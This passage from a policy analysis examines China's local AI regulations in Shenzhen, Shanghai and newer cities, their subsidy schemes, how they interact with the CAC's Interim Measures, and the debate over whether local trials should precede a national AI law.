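Filing has also spread far beyond general chatbots. 南都大数据研究院 found that more than 90% of Guangdong's filed models are for particular industries. They include one for supervising canteens and another for household appliances. A canteen model seems unlikely to mobilise society, so either officials read Article 17 very broadly, or companies file to be safe and because a filing number helps them sell.

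### Cities pay for development, and the CAC controls release

Shenzhen gives developers a financial reason to file their models with the CAC. Since May 2026, the city's "model vouchers" have covered up to 30% of what a local company pays to use an AI model, but only if the model has a CAC filing, according to the Shenzhen industry bureau's *打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026). A company can normally claim up to 1 million yuan a year, and 2 million at most. Developers without a filing therefore have to compete with rivals whose customers are subsidised.

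None of the ten schemes in that document pays a developer for completing the filing, but Shenzhen's Longgang district does. Its *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施* offers support for each model that passes the national procedure. An earlier draft proposed 2 million yuan (about $290,000) each for the first ten high-performing models to pass, though the final terms may differ. A similar payment is hard to find in Shanghai, but one of its districts may offer one. Guangzhou plans a municipal centre to help companies with filing and testing, according to 羊城晚报's *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026).

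Most city money goes to earlier stages of development. 深圳市科技创新局 (2026) covers up to half the cost of renting computing power for training, or 60% for start-ups, with a cap of 10 million yuan. The city also pays up to 30% of the purchase price of training data, with a cap of 2 million yuan, under 深圳市政务服务和数据管理局's *2026年深圳市人工智能语料券专项资金申报指南* (2026). Developers could receive up to 5 million yuan for products that work in the city government's own offices under 深圳市政务服务和数据管理局's *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025).

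In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for using models and 100 million for data, in 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025). The city offered all three kinds again in 2026, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026).

The roles of promoter and gatekeeper are less separate in the local offices. Shanghai's cyberspace office registers applications for the CAC system and co-signed the city's 2023 plan to support large models, 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), which cites the Shanghai Regulations as a basis. Such an office can tell companies early what the regulator will want, but it also has a reason to want local firms to pass. For filings, the CAC limits this risk by making the final decision. Registered applications get no such second check, although the models they use have already had one.

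### If a city regulation and the Measures conflict

The Interim Measures are departmental rules issued by the central government, and the Legislation Law ranks them neither above nor below local regulations. If the two differ on the same matter and it's unclear which applies, Article 106 requires the State Council to give an opinion. If it favours the local regulation, that regulation applies in its territory. If it favours the departmental rules, it must ask the standing committee of the National People's Congress to decide. This extra step protects local legislatures, because the State Council would otherwise have the final say on rules issued by ministries it oversees.

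A court may face the problem first. In cases against the government, Chinese courts must apply local regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, under Article 63 of the Administrative Litigation Law. That seems to favour the cities, but 2004 guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives priority to departmental rules where a national law or State Council regulation authorised them to fill in details, or where a market needs uniform national rules. The same guidance gives local regulations priority on local affairs. A judge who still can't decide must suspend the case and refer the question upwards.

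Under that guidance, the Measures would probably prevail on the release of a chatbot, because an online service reaches the whole country. A city would have a stronger case for applying its own rules to how it allocates its computing power.

Shenzhen's position is more complicated because it can adapt national rules. Article 101 lets these adaptations prevail inside the zone but doesn't mention departmental rules. A zone that can depart from a State Council regulation can arguably also depart from a lower-ranking CAC rule, but the Measures are based on national laws whose basic principles still bind the zone. Shenzhen might be able to justify a simpler complaints procedure, but a general exemption from security assessment would be much harder to defend. Shanghai's power to adapt rules in Pudong does cover departmental rules, but the Shanghai Regulations aren't based on that power.

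Beijing can also review and annul local regulations without waiting for a dispute. Local legislatures must send new regulations to the central authorities within 30 days of publication. The State Council, the Supreme People's Court and several other bodies can require the national standing committee to review a regulation, and any company or citizen can suggest a review (Article 110). If the reviewers find a problem, the local legislature has two months to say whether it will amend or repeal the text. The standing committee can annul a local regulation that contravenes the constitution, a national law or a State Council regulation (Article 108). That list does not include departmental rules such as the Interim Measures, so a conflict with them alone would not be grounds for annulment.

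It's unclear whether anyone has raised a formal conflict over these three texts. Companies have little reason to dispute them, because a company can usually obey both the local regulations and the national Measures. Shenzhen's duty to explain algorithms, for instance, goes further than the Measures' general call for transparency but doesn't contradict it. A conflict would be more likely if Shanghai put unlabelled AI images on its proposed no-penalty list while the CAC was punishing companies for them. Even then, the CAC might settle the matter at the drafting stage, as it did with Shenzhen's data regulation.

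### An invented example

Suppose that a start-up in Shenzhen builds a chatbot to help tenants understand their leases. The company is invented, but the rules are real.

It spends 4 million yuan on rented computing power and 1 million on training data. City vouchers could cover up to 2.4 million yuan of the computing cost and 300,000 yuan of the data cost. The Shenzhen Regulations provide the general policy at this stage, and the departments' funding rules determine who gets the money.

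Staff then test the chatbot among themselves. The Interim Measures don't apply yet, but national law on personal information does, and Article 72 of the Shenzhen Regulations requires the company to assess the harm its product could do. The company would also be wise to keep records of where the training data came from. If the company invites 500 tenants to try the chatbot, it has probably begun to serve the public, since the Measures set no minimum number of users. A city trial under Shenzhen's Article 44 wouldn't change this, because that article deals with missing product standards and gives no exemption from filing.

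For the national launch, the company must file through Guangdong's cyberspace office if it trained its own model. If the chatbot calls another firm's filed model, the company registers with that office instead. From then on, the Measures govern the chatbot's output, labels and complaints procedure for tenants in Chengdu as well as Shenzhen. If a property company later buys a version only for its own staff, that version again falls outside the Measures.

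In Shanghai, the company would be subject to the Shanghai Regulations and could apply for different vouchers. The city covers up to 30% of computing rent, or 1.2 million yuan for this company, although joint support from the city and a district can reach 100% for up to a year. The data subsidy would also be 300,000 yuan. The city's regulation would not impose a general duty to assess harm, but the company could face a compliance review if Shanghai put such chatbots on its high-risk list. It would file or register through Shanghai's cyberspace office and have the same national duties at launch.

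## Are local AI laws a good route to a national one?

China's central authorities have said repeatedly that they want a national AI law, but have set no date for one. More cities and provinces are writing their own AI laws, which supporters describe as trials for the national law. Their value as trials depends on what a city can test and which cities do the testing.

### Where the national law stands

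The standing committee of the National People's Congress promised further research on AI legislation in its annual report, which its chair, Zhao Leji, presented on 9 March 2026, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). On 11 May the State Council went further, calling for faster work on "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" in the preface to its legislative plan for the year, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In its own plan, published the same day, the standing committee told the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting but did not say when it would review a bill.

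This commitment is weaker than it sounds. The State Council's plan lists 14 bills to send to the legislature in 2026, each with the body responsible for drafting it, and has a longer list of bills in preparation, but neither list includes an AI law.

In the latest official statement on the law, on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng said China would sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Wang is a deputy head of the high-technology department at the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency. The government would also improve separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, Wang said. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the statement, noted that China still had no national AI statute.

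The separate work is moving faster. Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026) reported that the National Data Administration published draft guidance on 26 November with twelve measures on data for AI. The draft would apply China's system of data property rights to AI training, encourage companies to pay for data, and improve the rules on who is liable when data is transferred. It is policy guidance and would not replace a statute.

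### The second wave of local laws

Suzhou, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, has had an AI regulation in force since 1 December 2026. 钛媒体's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026) calls it the first from a prefecture-level city, which is the ordinary rank below a province and slightly below Shenzhen's. Suzhou has no special economic zone, so it passed the regulation with only an ordinary city's narrow law-making power. Guangzhou, Nanjing, Wuxi and Hangzhou are drafting their own. Local legislatures evidently interpret the limits on their law-making power loosely.

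| | Stage reached | Similar to Shenzhen or Shanghai | Newer provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | In force 1 December 2026 | Opening of application scenarios, public service platforms | Joint planning of data, computing, electricity and networks |
| Guangzhou | Third reading planned for October 2026 | Scenario list, open data, first purchases, graded supervision | Protection for state investors whose funds lose money |
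| Xiamen | First reading 26 August 2026 | Affordable computing for small firms, graded supervision | AI advisers posted to departments and industrial parks |
| Nanjing | First reading June 2026 | First purchases, vehicle trials, limited trials of uncertain technology | Support for one-person companies |

Guangzhou's draft would require the city to publish its public data list and its scenario list every year, 羊城晚报 reported. It would also ban self-driving and medical systems without an effective way for a person to intervene. Managers of state investment funds would not receive a bad evaluation for a disappointing investment if they had done their checks, followed procedure and gained nothing personally, according to 新浪财经's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026). This would help because an official who fears blame for one failed start-up has good reason to avoid all of them. The city planned to vote in October,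 第一财经's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026) reported, but in mid-October 瞭望 still described the third reading as upcoming.

Xiamen, in Fujian province, is drafting its AI law as a special economic zone regulation. Under the draft, AI advisers would help public bodies and companies find uses for the technology, according to 厦门日报's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026). Zheng Xuwei, a member of the city congress's finance committee, justified the law by the zone's role in trying things first. But most of the measures the newspaper describes are ordinary industrial support, and it mentions no national rule that Xiamen would set aside.

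Nanjing's draft has 62 articles. According to 扬子晚报's *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (2026), it encourages public bodies to order AI products before they exist or to be their first buyers, which resembles Shanghai's purchasing rules. It also supports "one-person companies", whose founders use AI for work that would normally need staff. Jiangsu, the province that contains Nanjing and Suzhou, is also writing a law. Its legislature held a first reading in July and plans to adopt the text in early 2027, according to 扬子晚报's *事关江苏人工智能产业发展* (2026).

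The drafts borrow openly from 2022. Most have a chapter on application scenarios, and they keep the two cities' graded approach to risk.

Guangdong's draft matters most to Shenzhen, which is in that province. By mid-October the draft had been through public consultation and was about to go to the provincial legislature. Once passed, it would apply in Shenzhen as in the rest of Guangdong. Shenzhen wouldn't have to repeal its own regulation, because its power to adapt national rules inside the zone also covers provincial regulations. Guangdong's text would cover matters that Shenzhen's 2022 regulation doesn't, such as the "token economy", meaning trade in AI services priced by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes).

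The outcome is harder to predict if both texts cover the same subject differently. Suppose Guangdong listed hiring software as high-risk and Shenzhen's criteria did not. Shenzhen could argue that its version prevails, but it isn't obvious that a clause from 2022 "adapts" a provincial rule that didn't yet exist. It would be safer for Shenzhen to amend its regulation to state the departure openly.

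### Trials first, or a national text now?

In an interview with Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that China should wait to pass a unified AI law until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules work in practice. AI works so differently from one industry to another, in Zhi's view, that a law covering everything might contain only vague principles. Zhi thinks China should keep writing narrow rules for urgent problems, as it has for recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the misuse of face recognition. Court cases, local laws and trial legislation can supply examples in the meantime.

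The interview's other guest, Dai Xin of Peking University's law school, also values what Chinese regulators learned from social media, games and e-commerce. But Dai wants legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework, and does not argue for local trials first. The framework would direct the whole industry's attention to certain social values and settle which authority decides what, and by which procedure. This difference between the two scholars is easy to miss in English because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) runs their answers together.

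Zhi's argument works well for subjects that a city controls. Shanghai, for example, can try several ways of sharing computing power and drop the ones that fail. The argument is much weaker for the gaps Zhi most wants lawmakers to fill, including ownership of data, copyright in training material and liability for harm. The Legislation Law reserves the basic civil system for national statutes, so a city can't experiment freely with any of these. The experts and local officials whom 瞭望 interviewed favoured local laws but also said that liability, citizens' rights and problems that cross regional borders need national legislation.

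Local AI laws have little room to change the rules on copyright. Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, proposes in its draft to widen "appropriately" the fair use of copyrighted training data, according to 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026), but it can't amend the national Copyright Law. Even the Interim Measures don't settle the matter. Courts can use them as evidence of how carefully a provider should behave, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether it infringed copyright, the lawyer Zeng Lin explained in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力* (2026). Even ten years of city trials would therefore not settle whether training a model on an illustrator's pictures infringes copyright.

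In October 2026, four legal and legislative institutes at Zhejiang University issued version 1.0 of a proposed national AI law. It responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many steps before launch and heavy burdens on small firms, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026). Those complaints fit national procedures such as filing better than they fit anything in the Shenzhen or Shanghai regulations.

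Version 2.0 followed on 7 November, with rules for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, reported examples given by Li Wenlong, who drafted the text. An agent that a user has asked only to compare two restaurants' prices may not place an order. If it orders the wrong meal anyway, whether the order binds the user is a separate question from who pays for the mistake. The model's provider, the company offering the agent and the payment service would each be liable for the part it controlled, according to its fault and its share in causing the loss. A platform that already lets its own agent order through an interface could not refuse another company's agent the same access merely because that company is a rival.

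杨 traces none of these rules to a city regulation. The draft relies on the Civil Code for the effect of an agent's orders, and the problem is newer than the 2022 laws. So at least this part of a national law doesn't seem to have needed a local trial. But the draft is still only a proposal from scholars, and the legislature has no duty to consider it.

Some scholars support both local and national AI laws. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, who co-wrote a scholars' draft of a national AI law published in 2024, later told 瞭望 that local laws were exploratory steps towards national ones. The legislature's staff may also be moving towards a middle position. Wang Hongyu, a division chief in its legal research office, has signalled a tailored approach to AI legislation, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

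### Copying, weak duties and a divided market

Named critics of the local AI laws are hard to find in the Chinese press, but the drafts are open to some objections, most obviously that they copy one another. Wen Yuheng, a colleague of Zhang's, sees the similarity as a good sign. Wen told 瞭望 that places facing the same risks have arrived at similar rules, which suggests a consensus that national lawmakers could use.

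The similarity between local AI laws is weak evidence that their approach to risk works, because the newer drafts took it from Shenzhen and Shanghai rather than reaching it independently. There is little public evidence that anyone in those two cities has applied it, so eight places can adopt the same clause without learning whether it works. The similarity is better evidence for scenario lists, because Shenzhen's congress has at least inspected how the city uses them.

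Promotion laws bound few people or companies in 2022, but newer drafts would bind more. Jiangsu's draft would require providers of AI used in fields such as healthcare, finance and the courts to explain a decision when an affected person asks. Shenzhen's regulation doesn't clearly give people that right. Hangzhou's draft would require providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and to tell users about their limitations. It also targets employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissing staff.

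Other new duties only repeat national rules. The drafts in Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou would make generative AI providers prevent illegal output, as the Interim Measures already do. Repeating a requirement in a local regulation could still strengthen it in cases against the government, because courts give local regulations more weight than departmental rules such as the Interim Measures.

Firmer local duties make the rules more likely to divide the market. A company selling the same diagnostic software in Shenzhen, Nanjing and Hangzhou might soon need a plain explanation for the public, an individual explanation on request and a fairness assessment. Nick Chan, a Hong Kong lawyer and member of the national legislature, argued in March that AI legislation could provide consistent standards. Most local clauses offer support, and the national filing system already gives chatbots a single route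 to market, so local rules are less of an obstacle to launching a product than to selling it. A city that controls a list of recommended products can favour its own companies. The State Council's 2026 plan includes a regulation on a unified national market, which might limit such favouritism.

A national law would not remove every division in the rules, because ministries create some of these divisions. Procuratorate Daily warned that when each department makes rules only for its own field, the rules can miss risks that span several fields. Departments write most narrow rules, so this warning is a reason not to rely on those rules alone. The newspaper also reported that scholars were beginning to agree that China should neither attempt one comprehensive law in a single step nor let the technology develop without rules.

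### The case of self-driving vehicles

Shenzhen has also passed a narrower law, which is a better test of the argument. The Standing Committee of Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress passed *Administration of Smart and Connected Vehicles* (2022) on 23 June 2022, ten weeks before the AI regulation. It specifies who pays after an accident, which the AI regulation left open. If the car was at fault and had a driver, the driver pays. If it was fully autonomous and had nobody at the wheel, the owner or manager pays and can then seek compensation from the manufacturer for a defect.

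Four years later, on 25 August 2026, the standing committee began reviewing a national bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law, with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. At first sight, this fits the pattern that supporters of local trials would predict, in which a city writes a rule and gains experience with it before the country follows.

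The national government had already proposed a provision on testing, selling and using automated vehicles in 2021, the year before Shenzhen passed its regulation, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). Xinhua and NPC Observer document the sequence of events, but neither mentions Shenzhen as a source for the 2026 bill or documents any other link between the two texts.

National drafters may still have learned from Shenzhen between 2021 and 2026, when a single provision grew into a chapter. They could also have learned from other cities, from manufacturers, or from seeing more self-driving cars on the road. Shared wording on accident liability would be better evidence of borrowing than the timing, and an official explanation that credited Shenzhen would be better still.

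The road bill also shows how long a national law can take. The government first sought comments on a comprehensive revision in 2015, and NPC Observer expects the bill to need three reviews before it passes. A comprehensive AI law could easily take as long, since it would cover a wider subject and concern more ministries. This delay is the best practical argument for local laws. Shenzhen had rules for driverless cars that companies could plan around while the national revision was still in preparation. The CAC's departmental rules were quicker than either the local or the national law, but rules of that kind can't settle who pays for a crash.

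### What can two rich cities teach the rest?

A successful trial can mislead if the place that ran it is unusual. *Policy Experimentation in China*, a paper by the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang first circulated in 2021, examines this problem. It uses government documents to compile a record of 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020, and compares the places that took part with those that did not.

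More than 80% of the experiments took place in richer-than-average areas. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to politicians wanting the trials to succeed. Local leaders hoping for promotion also put more money and effort into trials than the rest of the country could match once the policy became national. The central government did not fully allow for either effect when it judged the results, so some policies looked better in trials than they turned out to be nationally.

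These findings don't transfer directly to AI laws. Wang and Yang studied trials launched by central bodies, whereas most cities with AI laws wrote them on their own initiative. Shenzhen is a partial exception, because a central reform plan encouraged its law. Self-selection probably makes the bias worse, since a city with few AI companies has little reason to pass a law promoting AI. To find out whether Shanghai's regulation helped its industry, a researcher would also need a similar city without one, and few Chinese cities resemble Shanghai.

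The bias affects some clauses more than others. Any city can easily write a ban on price discrimination, and the ban might work much the same anywhere. Support for computing power depends on money, and a poor prefecture could not copy Shanghai's vouchers. Scenario lists need hospitals, factories and public offices with problems that AI can solve, and nearby companies that can solve them. Risk assessment needs officials who can understand a model, and Shenzhen can recruit them far more easily than a small inland city.

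Shenzhen and Shanghai are prosperous coastal cities, and every place in 瞭望's survey of new local laws is also in a prosperous coastal province (Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Fujian or Guangdong). National lawmakers would learn more from a trial in a poorer inland province, with a published budget and a comparable neighbour that had no such law, than from another coastal draft.
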